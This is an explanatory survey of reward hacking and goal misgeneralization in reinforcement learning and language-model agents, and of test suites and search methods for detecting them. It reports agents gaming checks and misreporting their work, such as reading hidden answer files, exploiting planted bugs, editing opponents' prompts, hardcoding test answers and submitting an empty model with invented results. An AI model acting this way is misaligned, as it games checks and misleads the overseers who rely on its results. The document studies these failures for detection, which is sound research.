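# Searching for environments that make an agent game its reward function

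## How a reward function and its designer's intent come apart

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers. A designer writes this rule, or trains a model to supply it, as a stand-in for what they want. It tends to work in the situations the designer had in mind, but in others the program can score highly without doing what the designer wants. People often discover those situations by accident, so several research groups have built methods to generate them on purpose, before anyone relies on the reward.

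The *agent* is the program that acts, such as a robot controller, a game player or a language model with tools. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, which maps the current time step and state to a probability for each action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects in one run. A *level* is one setting of everything that can vary in the environment, such as the layout of a maze or the positions of the cars in a traffic scene. The *candidate objective* is the reward function, learned reward model or automatic grader under test. The *intended objective* is what the designer wants, and nobody writes it down in full. Many researchers call the candidate objective a "proxy reward" and the intended objective a "true reward". In experiments, they write down a true reward so that they can measure how much damage gaming the proxy does, but one is rarely available outside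 the laboratory.

### The lava map

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to drive across a grid to a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, so her reward favours short routes and discourages driving on the grass. She does not think of lava. In their experiments the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, and a robot that took Alice's reward literally could drive straight into the lava. (They used the example to motivate a method that infers the true reward from the designed one.)

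In an illustrative example with simpler numbers than the paper's, reaching the target earns 10 points and each step loses 1. Entering lava has no penalty because Alice left it out of the reward function. A route through one lava cell takes 4 steps, and the detour around it takes 8. If someone had asked Alice about lava, she would have set a penalty of 100 points for entering it.

| Route | Steps | Return on the candidate objective | Return on the intended objective |
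|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6 − 100 = −94 |
| Detour | 8 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximises its return drives through lava when doing so shortens its route. On a map without lava, the two objectives give every route the same return, so no test there can show the mistake. A test on a map with lava may not show it either. If the lava lies in a far corner, the shortest route misses it and the robot behaves as Alice wants. The mistake shows only on a map where driving through lava saves steps, but no more than 100, because Alice would accept the lava herself to save more than that. Such a map is a *distinguishing level*, a level where pursuing the proxy goal requires different behaviour from pursuing the true goal.

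Skalse and colleagues gave the general definition in 2022. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) states it, a proxy is "hackable" if there is a pair of policies where the proxy gives a strictly higher score to the one that is strictly worse under the true reward. The two routes are such a pair. Hackability is also very hard to avoid. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Skalse and colleagues showed that when the agent may follow any stochastic policy, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is constant, meaning that its value is the same whatever the agent does. (This leaves aside pairs that rank all policies identically.) Less trivial unhackable pairs do exist if the policies are restricted to deterministic ones or to a finite family. Almost any candidate objective can therefore be gamed in principle, so it is more useful to ask whether a real optimiser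 reaches the bad policy in a level that the agent might meet, and how much harm that policy does there.

### Three kinds of failure

The lava route is a case of *specification gaming*, or *reward hacking*, in which the agent optimises a wrong reward well. Wrong rewards are common. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) note in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that designers use proxies because the true reward is harder to measure or optimise. They built nine faulty rewards across four simulated settings (traffic control, COVID policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game). Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, for instance by penalising lane changes too little. Others measured a different quantity for the same concept, or measured the right quantity in only part of the environment.

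Their clearest example is a car merging onto a highway. The true reward was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small policy networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp and never merge. This raised the average speed because most of the cars were on the highway and no longer had to slow down, but the passengers on the ramp stayed where they were. Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward, and in four of those the behaviour changed abruptly as the network grew. A designer who tests a reward with a weak agent can therefore miss its flaws.

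In *goal misgeneralization*, by contrast, the reward is correct, but the agent learns a different goal that coincided with it in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is worth 10 points and everything else is worth 0. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right always led to the coin. When the coin was placed at random, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result, with no change to the reward.

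An agent can fail because it competently pursues the wrong goal or because it can no longer act competently. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one environment. An agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that it does not know at the start. During training, an expert bot visits them in the right order, so the agent learns to follow the bot. If the researchers flip the agent's view upside down, it can no longer navigate competently and gets stuck near the top of the map. If they replace the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully follows it and keeps collecting penalties, although it can observe them. The competent failure is also worse, because following the anti-expert earned a large negative total reward, while acting at random or doing nothing would usually have earned 0 or 1.

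Both teams tried to make the distinction precise. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ (a recorded sequence of states and actions): a mixture of goal-directed agents, each pursuing some possible reward, and a mixture of "devices", which are policies without a goal. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and, on average over its trajectories, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), meaning that the goal-directed explanation fits better. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to perform well. The distinction is clear in a gridworld but less clear elsewhere. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that in real settings a wrong goal may often cause a failure of capability too, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

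For anyone looking for failures, the main practical difference is whether the score reveals them. Suppose Alice corrects her reward so that lava carries a penalty of 100. A robot that learned to head for the eastern edge, because every training target was there, now crosses lava on its way to the wrong place, and its return falls far below zero. A robot with a broken camera sits still and loses a point per step. Alice can detect both failures from the return alone. Under her original reward, the robot in the lava gets a return of 6, the best available on that map, so the return gives her no reason to look further.

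### How people find out

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, 16 of them new and first-hand. It sorts reward hacking into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the remedy is to change what earns reward. In the second, the environment has too few constraints. A bug or omission lets the agent bypass the challenge, even if the reward is reasonable, and the remedy is to repair the environment.

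The boat race CoastRunners is an example of a flawed reward. Researchers at OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, assuming that it reflected finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and hit other boats, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the agent would have circled forever on a track without the lagoon. As with the lava, a flaw in the reward can be visible only in some levels.

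The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which each agent controls one unit in a small battle, provides one example for each group. The designers rewarded damage to enemy health or shields, and one type of enemy has shields that grow back. The agents learned to repeatedly let the shields recover and shoot them down again instead of killing the enemy. In other early runs, without that shaped reward, the agents learned to walk out of the area in which they had control, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought quite well for them. The designers fixed this by changing the environment's boundary logic. If they had instead added a penalty for leaving, the episode would have counted as a flawed reward, so the classification depends partly on which repair people choose.

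In the dungeon game NetHack, Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character who lives between the fourth and ninth levels. The agent passed the success check in 40% of runs, far more than any earlier method. Recordings showed that it stayed on the first level, where it hunted and ate a yellow mold. Eating the mold causes hallucinations that make every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance, and eventually one next to the agent looked like the Oracle. The success check tested only for that image. Earlier algorithms had never found this loophole, and the researchers suspected that their agent found it because it explored better. If so, the fact that weaker agents hadn't exploited the check was no evidence that it was sound.

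People caught several of these exploits only because they examined the behaviour behind a high score. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the StarCraft benchmark, recalled that rewards were rising and the team thought training was going to plan until they watched the behaviour. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator circuit, and one design earned a near-perfect fitness score. An oscilloscope then showed that it was not oscillating stably. The circuit had become a radio receiver and was amplifying signals from nearby computers. Anecdotes like these cannot show how often exploits occur, and they leave out every exploit that nobody noticed. But they do support the advice of Dharna and colleagues not to trust a new objective even after extensive experimentation.

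### What a search for failures needs

Searching for these cases before deployment requires a space of environments, an optimiser that chooses among them, and an independent check. The check is any way of determining, without relying on the candidate objective, whether the behaviour was what the designer wanted.

Alice's space could be every 10-by-10 grid of dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The space has to include lava, because no map without it would expose her error. With four options per cell there are 4^100 grids, more than 10^60, so she cannot try them all. The optimiser has to use the results from earlier maps to pick the next one. It could favour maps where the robot's behaviour changes sharply, or maps with high *regret*, where the best possible policy would earn much more reward than the robot does. The robot also has to be good at maximising Alice's reward on each map, since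 a clumsy one might miss the shortcut and leave the fault undetected.

Neither part helps if the search then uses Alice's reward to judge whether the run went well. The lava route has a return of 6 and the detour has 2, so by that measure the robot made the right choice and its regret is zero. The search needs a separate mechanism to detect that the robot drove into lava. Software testers call such a mechanism a *test oracle*, and *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) describes the *oracle problem*, which is that an oracle may not exist, or may be impractical to use, for programs with complex output. The problem is severe for autonomous systems, because it can be extremely hard to decide whether their behaviour meets the requirements.

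The check is the hard part because a complete one would be the intended objective itself, and a designer who had that could train on it. Every usable check is therefore partial. A rule such as "never enter lava" works, but only if someone has already thought of lava. A reference solution can settle whether a behavior is an exploit, where one exists. A person can judge cases that no rule covers, but slowly, and a judge model is faster but makes errors of its own. Researchers also have to choose what counts as an exploit. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, recommends that any report on reward hacking state the rule it used. Without that rule, a count of exploits is hard to interpret.

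A search can also exploit a check that captures only part of what the designer wants. Dharna and colleagues describe Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. Its first version ranked prompts by the probability that a classifier assigned to "unsafe". The search found prompts that worked, but also strange prompts that led the classifier to label safe answers as unsafe, which filled the archive with ineffective attacks. The team replaced the score with a judge that compares answers, which proved more resilient.

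The problem is tractable because judging one concrete run is much easier than writing a complete rule in advance. Alice could not have listed every terrain her robot might meet, but she could learn what she forgot from a single recording of it in the lava. This works as long as she can see what went wrong. In a 2017 experiment, people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was holding an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle, and the researchers had to add visual depth cues before the judges could tell the difference.

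## Hand-built test suites with known loopholes

The simplest independent check is for people to build a small environment with a known loophole and decide beforehand which behaviour counts as using it. A fixed collection of such environments is a *hand-built suite*. Automatic search is worth the extra effort only if it finds failures that these suites miss.

### A visible reward and a hidden score

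*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) is an early suite of this kind. Each environment is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells with two scores: a reward function, which the agent sees and learns from, and a performance function, which the agent never sees and which measures what the designers want. An environment poses a "specification problem" if the two functions differ, and a "robustness problem" if they are identical but something else makes the task hard, such as lava that moves between training and testing. The designers could write down the intended objective in full only because the grids are so small.

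One grid is a simplified version of the boat race in CoastRunners. The boat moves around a ring of eight tiles, four of which have an arrow pointing clockwise. It loses 1 point per step and gains 3 points when it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. The designers want the boat to sail laps. A lap takes 8 steps and crosses 4 arrows, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4 points, or half a point per step. The boat can earn points at the same rate by stepping onto an arrow tile and back off again, which takes 2 steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point. The performance function counts clockwise movement minus anticlockwise movement, so laps score above zero and moving back and forth scores zero.

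| Behaviour over 100 steps | Visible return | Net clockwise steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sailing laps | about 50 | about 100 |
| Stepping back and forth | 50 | 0 |

A boat that sails laps but wastes a few steps earns less than one that moves back and forth perfectly, so the reward is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and both learned to move back and forth. In another grid, where the agents had to water tomatoes, they learned to put a bucket over their heads, which made every plant look watered. This did not surprise the researchers, because neither algorithm has a way to work out what a designer meant. They built the grids to test future algorithms that might.

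*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts the grids into text. At each step a language model receives the grid as characters, a record of its last four steps and a list of actions. The prompt contains nothing about the goal, the reward or safety, partly because a model that recognised the test might imitate safe behaviour it had read about. The researchers ran four models for 100 episodes of up to 50 steps, and concluded that models game specifications without training on the task.

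The boat race scores support that conclusion only weakly. In 50 steps, sailing laps and going back and forth can each earn at most about 25 points of visible reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 24.07, with a hidden score of 48.42, so it sailed almost perfect laps. GPT-5-mini went back and forth in a run that the paper illustrates, but it averaged only 9.43 visible points, with a hidden score of 12.66. A model gaming the reward well would have a visible score near 25 and a hidden score near 0. GPT-5-mini looks more like a model that had not worked out the task, which the researchers had not explained to it. When they told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96.

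Their training experiments give clearer evidence. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. Before training, the models scored near the floor on both measures. In the boat race, the two largest models ended with about 22 visible points and a hidden score near 0, which is what stepping back and forth produces. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, because the models found this loop immediately and never tried a full lap. Poor exploration can't be the whole explanation, because laps earn no more visible reward than the loop, so a model that had tried both would still have had no reason to prefer laps.

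An agent can also get a good hidden score by misunderstanding the environment. One grid has a tile that may switch the agent off, and a safe agent neither avoids the tile nor disables it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 there, about the maximum, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect and walked into it on purpose.

Small grids are very different from the work that people give to language-model agents. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) comes a little closer to that work by recasting five of the grids as realistic tasks with the same reward structure. For example, the boat race becomes a support desk where the agent can game the metrics for resolved tickets.

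### Planted loopholes and an automatic flag

Designing each environment from scratch is slow. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) instead add loopholes to existing games. They start from TextArena, an open-source collection of text games, and put a *wrapper* around each game, a layer of software that every action passes through. The wrapper gives the agent a mock filesystem, with commands to list, read, move, write, encrypt and decrypt files. The game's own reward stays the same. They then plant loopholes among harmless files.

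Each loophole has a function h(obs, a), which equals 1 if action a, taken after observation obs, uses the loophole, and 0 otherwise. The wrapper receives every action and can compute h exactly, so no person or judge model has to interpret the run. The project page of Roth and colleagues shows how a developer can wrap a game in a few lines of code and read a flag called "reward_hack" after each move.

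In the Wordle environment, for example, the agent has to guess a secret five-letter word in a limited number of attempts. A file one folder down contains the answer, and opening it raises the flag. The agent can also read the game's source code, where the researchers have planted a bug. If a guess is too short, the game fills the missing places with letters from the secret word. An agent that guesses the single letter "a" therefore gets feedback on four correct letters. Submitting a guess that is too short also raises the flag.

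The suite has four types of loophole:

| Loophole | What raises the flag | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | Reading the file with the answer | 13 single-player |
| Logical bug | Using the planted bug in a move | 5 of the same 13 |
| Prompt reading | Reading a file that holds the opponent's instructions | 8 two-player |
| Prompt editing | Writing to a file that feeds text to the opponent | the same 8 |

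That makes 21 games, including Sudoku, Minesweeper, Battleship and several negotiations. Roth and colleagues tested 12 models, with five runs of three consecutive games in each environment. A model's *hack rate* is the share of its runs in which it used a loophole at least once. The average over the four types ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

| Model | Hidden solution | Logical bug | Prompt reading | Prompt editing | Average |
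|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |
| Mean of all 12 | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% | 17.2% |

A model's exploit rate on one type of loophole poorly predicts its rate on another. Grok opened the hidden solution in more than half of its runs but never edited an opponent's prompt. Gemini had the lowest rate of all 12 models on logical bugs and by far the highest on prompt editing. The ranking therefore depends on which loopholes the researchers included. Without prompt editing, Gemini's average would fall to 16.5% and o3's would rise to 21.4%, and the two would swap places. The samples are also small, with at most 25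 runs per model for logical bugs (five games, five runs each).

The flag is objective, but people had to choose what counts as a hack. The standard Wordle prompt tells the agent that it can use the filesystem and doesn't put any file off limits, yet reading the solution file counts as a hack even if the agent then ignores the answer. Roth and colleagues accept that a model may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident, but they argue that many of the hacks were deliberate. They cite reasoning logs in which models call a planted bug a cheat or an exploit before using it. They also had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory carried over between games. A model that had used the loophole once almost always used it again.

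### What raises and lowers the rate

Models cheat more when a task is harder to solve honestly. Roth and colleagues cut the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, raised the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle from three to seven, and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. For most of the five models they tested, the hack rate rose with each increase in difficulty.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found the same pattern in longer computer tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The harder variants kept the same exploits available but roughly doubled the honest work, from a median of 12 tool calls to 23. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which used no exploits in the standard tasks, used them in 1.8% and 1.2% of the harder cases. Those two increases are too small to be significant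 alone, but it is unlikely that all 13 rates rose by chance. An exploit rate of zero on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model won't use exploits on harder ones.

The hack rate also depends on how easily the agent can find the loophole. In Wordle, Roth and colleagues tested settings that ranged from giving the solution file's location in the prompt to encrypting the file and placing it deep in a crowded directory tree. The hack rate fell as the file became harder to reach. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file in every run when the prompt gave its location, and in no run at any harder setting.

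Forbidding hacks helps, but how much varies between suites. In TextArena, an explicit ban lowered the hacking rate but not to zero. Threatening the model with replacement if it lost made little difference. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extends planted loopholes to command-line tasks and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An instruction not to hack also reduced the rate there but did not eliminate hacking. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, seven agents hacked in 57.1% of runs. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid.

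Each rate applies to a model in a particular environment with a particular prompt. The gap between 8.5% in one suite and 57.1% in another is weak evidence of which models are more trustworthy, because the designers chose how tempting and how visible to make the loopholes.

### Exploits that nobody planted

Thaman's suite instead copies common practice, in which grading scripts and other files sit next to the task where the agent can read them. He states that he added no deliberate exploits, though the environments do contain decoy files, which differ only slightly from planted loopholes. In one task, the agent must find certain trace IDs in a 50 MB log, which takes about eight honest tool calls. In one run, o3 found a file of the grader's metadata and copied the IDs from it in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It read the submission checker, saw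 that the checker never loaded the model file, and submitted an empty model file with invented results.

Thaman had no planted file to watch, so he detected exploits with fixed rules that scan the log of each run for suspicious events, such as reading the grader's metadata, changing a protected file or producing a result without the steps that it depends on. A separate grader, outside the agent's reach, recomputes the correct answer. He checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand, and found three false alarms among the flagged runs and no exploits among the unflagged ones. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for the two Claude 4.5 models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman treats these figures as lower bounds because the rules may miss new kinds of exploit.

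Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared ways of detecting exploits. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with a test script and a file of test cases that the agent could read and edit. An agent could cheat by writing the expected answers into its program, or by changing the tests. The researchers tried three detectors:

- *Held-out tests.* They kept back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. A program that passes the visible tests and fails a held-out one is suspect.
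- *File-edit detection.* A script reports any change to the test files.
- *Judge models.* A language model reads the problem and the submitted program, and decides whether the program is an honest attempt.

Held-out tests failed some honest programs and passed some shortcuts. Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one, but four of them were honest programs that were too slow or missed an edge case. In three other cases, Claude Code submitted a shortcut that did not solve the general problem but passed every test because the test cases covered the problem poorly. Some attempts to hardcode answers failed even the visible tests, so examining only successful runs would miss them. File-edit detection repeatedly flagged Gemini for deleting the test script after its correct program had passed, probably because it had learned in training to clean up temporary files. File-edit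 detection also can't catch hardcoded answers, because they leave the test files unchanged.

The judges did best. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program and missed no known case. People reviewed mainly the submissions that some detector had flagged, 27 problems in all, so an exploit that every detector missed would not appear in the count. The dataset held only 12 confirmed cases. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that contest problems are probably easy to judge. In an earlier study, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini found that judges did much worse on SWE-bench, where agents repair bugs in large code bases.

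Nine of the problems had faulty tests, which rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. OpenAI's Codex hardcoded answers in 44.4% of these, compared with 0.7% of the problems with sound tests. For some faulty problems, cheating was practically the only way to pass. The researchers had found seven of the nine with GPT-5 beforehand and noticed the other two only while reviewing runs by hand. A fixed suite can therefore reveal flaws that its builders did not know about, if someone reads what the agents did.

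### Willingness to exploit and unknown flaws

The builder of a hand-written test suite knows which behaviour is wrong, and can give every model the same tasks and repeat them after a change. This let Thaman compare DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share a base architecture and pretraining data. The exploit rate was 0.6% for V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating examples, and 13.9% for R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement. Thaman also found that restricting file access, randomising intermediate files, checking individual steps and protecting the grader together cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed. A search that generates new environments for each model makes such comparisons harder, because no two models face the same test.

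A planted loophole measures how willing a model is to use an exploit that it comes across. It cannot reveal an unknown flaw in a reward function, because the builder put the flaw there. *BAITBENCH* states that it tests propensity and does not try to list every way an agent could cheat. A developer who wants to know whether a new grader is sound has to find that grader's flaws first. A low hack rate on somebody else's loopholes doesn't help with that, because the model may never have encountered the flaw that matters.

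A suite of ordinary tasks can expose real flaws, but only when an agent happens to exploit them and someone notices. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) counts such cases in five existing benchmarks. Reward hacking generally increased from one model release to the next, then dropped with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Agents had access to the network or a project's version history in some configurations but not others, so the trend is only descriptive. People can repair the flaws these counts uncover, but the tasks stay fixed. A drop in the rate may mean that newer models cheat less, or that the old tasks have become so easy that the models have little reason to cheat. Gabor and colleagues suggest the second explanation as a possibility for a similar decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. A model may also recognise a well-known test and behave differently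 in it.

More importantly, the builders can include only failures they have thought of. Alice didn't think of lava when she wrote her reward, so she would not have put it in her test maps either. The hidden score in a gridworld has a similar limit, since Leike and colleagues fitted each performance function to one grid and do not expect it to work on others. They warn that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none.

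Even the automatic flag in TextArena depends on this kind of foresight, because Roth and colleagues assume that the original game has no bugs. If Minesweeper already had a bug that nobody had noticed, an agent could use it to win without triggering the flag, and the suite would record the win as legitimate.

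## Searching for starting conditions that cause known failures

A designer may know which outcome to avoid, such as a crash, but not which situations lead to it. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, an early DeepMind study, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) searched for those situations automatically. They took a trained agent and a rule that labels each run as a failure or a success, and looked for starting conditions from which the agent fails. They did not have to think of each dangerous situation themselves, as people do when they build a test suite by hand.

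### Why random testing misses rare failures

The usual test is to run the agent from randomly drawn starting conditions and count the failures. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that N runs contain no failure is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−Np) when p is small. For an agent that fails once in 100,000 runs:

| Random runs | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 37% |
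| 200,000 | 14% |
| 300,000 | 5% |

A tester therefore needs about 3/p runs, or 300,000, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. One failure is also too few to estimate the rate well. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the figures for a robot policy that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. One failure takes 2,800 runs on average, and the hundred failures that a precise estimate might need take about 280,000.

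In one experiment by Uesato and colleagues, the typical agent failed once in 110,000 runs. A developer would have needed about 330,000 random runs, more than in the agent's whole training, to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. With fewer runs, the developer could easily have concluded that the agent never failed.

### Learning from weaker agents

To search faster, the tester needs a *failure probability predictor*, a function f(x) that estimates how likely the agent is to fail from starting condition x. If f were exact, the quickest way to find a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly from the condition with the highest value. But learning f from the finished agent would require many of its failures, which are what the tester cannot find. Uesato and colleagues instead learned it from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often and whose runs the developers could log during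 training. Their method has five steps:

1. During training, record the starting condition of each run, the version of the agent, and whether it failed. The version includes how far training had progressed and how much random exploration the agent was using.
2. Discard the earliest runs, when the agent fails very often.
3. Train a neural network to predict failure from the starting condition and the version.
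4. Draw many starting conditions at random, score them all with the network, and run the finished agent only from the one with the highest score.
5. Repeat with a new draw until the agent fails.

Scoring a condition costs almost nothing compared with running the agent, so step 4 can consider thousands of conditions for each run.

The predictor can be useful even if it misjudges how often the finished agent fails. Suppose the failure probability is g(x) · h(θ), where g measures how difficult starting condition x is and h measures how fragile version θ of the agent is. An error in h multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking of conditions stays the same. The predictor can learn g from the many failures of the weak versions.

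### Correcting for the biased sample

A tester who picks difficult conditions will see far more failures than would occur in normal use. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each run a weight equal to the probability of drawing its starting condition in normal use divided by the probability of drawing it in the test. The estimated risk is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs. Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least if the test draws each condition in proportion to its normal probability times √f(x). In practice, the tester draws a condition at random and keeps it with probability √f(x).

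In an example with invented numbers, 1% of tracks have a hairpin bend. A car crashes in 1 in 100 runs on those tracks and 1 in a million on the rest, so its overall risk is about 1 in 10,000. If the predictor is exact, √f is 0.1 for a hairpin track and 0.001 for any other.

| | Hairpin tracks | Other tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Share in normal use | 1% | 99% |
| Share in the test | about 50% | about 50% |
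| Weight of each run | 0.02 | 2 |
| Expected crashes in 10,000 test runs | 50 | 0.005 |

The 50 crashes count as 50 × 0.02 = 1 crash in 10,000 runs, which is the correct rate. Random testing would produce one crash on average in the same number of runs, and often none.

The correction is unbiased even when the predictor is inaccurate, as long as the test can reach every condition in which the agent fails. But if the predictor gives a very low score to a kind of track on which the car crashes, the test will rarely include such tracks and will usually underestimate the risk. Later methods reduce this problem by drawing some of the runs from normal use, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does for rare errors by language models and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does for control systems. If a tenth of the runs come from normal use,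 no run can have a weight above 10. However, those runs are no better than random testing at finding a failure that the predictor has missed.

### Results in two simulators

In the *Driving* domain, an agent drove a car in the racing simulator TORCS. The starting condition was the track's shape, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. In *Humanoid*, an agent had to keep a simulated body standing. The starting condition was the body's pose, and the agent failed if the head dropped below 0.7 metres. The researchers compared their method with random testing and with replaying the conditions that had caused failures in training. The search figures are medians over five agents in each domain.

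| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to first failure, replay | no gain over random | 10,000 |
| Runs to first failure, predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median reduction in runs | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Runs to estimate risk, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate risk, predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Reduction in runs | 14 times | 34 times |

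The risk estimates had to fall within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of attempts. Their gains are smaller than the search's because a search can stop at the first failure of any kind, while an estimate has to cover all the ways the agent fails. The savings in time are also smaller than the savings in runs, because training the predictor takes time. With training time included, the search was 27 times faster than random testing in Driving and 61 times faster in Humanoid.

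The researchers also used the risk estimates to choose among 50 versions of a Humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those versions. The version chosen using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the last version was not a safe default.

### Do weak and strong agents fail in the same places?

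Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not work if the finished agent's failures looked nothing like those of its earlier versions. One of their Humanoid agents learned to handle every condition under which it had failed during training, but it still failed under others.

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption more directly by re-running thousands of logged conditions with the finished agent. The tests used a parking car, a humanoid that has to stay upright and a simulated self-driving car called DonkeyCar.

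| | Conditions re-run | Failures that now pass | Passes that now fail | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.6% → 1.4% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.0% → 6.6% |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 11.5% → 12.8% |

These figures imply that the finished agent passed in about 60% of the conditions logged as failures in Parking and Humanoid, and nearly 40% in DonkeyCar. Some of the changes are noise, since each label comes from a single run and the outcome can depend on chance. But predictors trained on the old labels were about as good at predicting the new ones. Given one failing and one passing condition, a simple neural network scored the failing one higher about 65% to 71% of the time on the old labels and 68% to 71% on the new ones, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests that the kinds of condition that cause failures mostly remain, even though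 individual failures often disappear. The result supports the assumption in the form that Uesato and colleagues need, although the simple predictor gives fairly weak guidance.

Xu and colleagues improved on it with a model that also learns from the step-by-step record of each run and predicts how a new run would unfold. In 50 runs, their best searches found an average of 14.5 new failures in Parking, 21.5 in Humanoid and 12.2 in DonkeyCar. They counted only conditions that had not already failed in training, because a search that starts from old failures can find them again. In one DonkeyCar search, 33 of about 37 failures were exact repeats.

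The original method's advantage over random testing varies between agents. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) ran it on three agents of their own, with 100 starting conditions each. It found 13 failures in parking and 5 in driving, while random testing found 1 in each. On a walking humanoid, both methods averaged 1 failure after rounding. A search that repeatedly altered old failures to raise their predicted risk found 27 failures in parking, 42 in driving and 4 on the humanoid. The agents could learn to handle all of these conditions with further training, so the tasks were not impossible.

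Biagiola and Tonella then trained agents in easier environments, which made old failures a poor guide to new ones. Replaying the old failures produced only one or two failures per 100 conditions. A predictor of how close the agent came to failing, measured in driving, for example, by how far the car strayed from the centre of the track, did better. It found 3 failures in parking, 12 in the humanoid task and 10 in driving. Near misses can therefore replace failures as training data if the tester can measure them.

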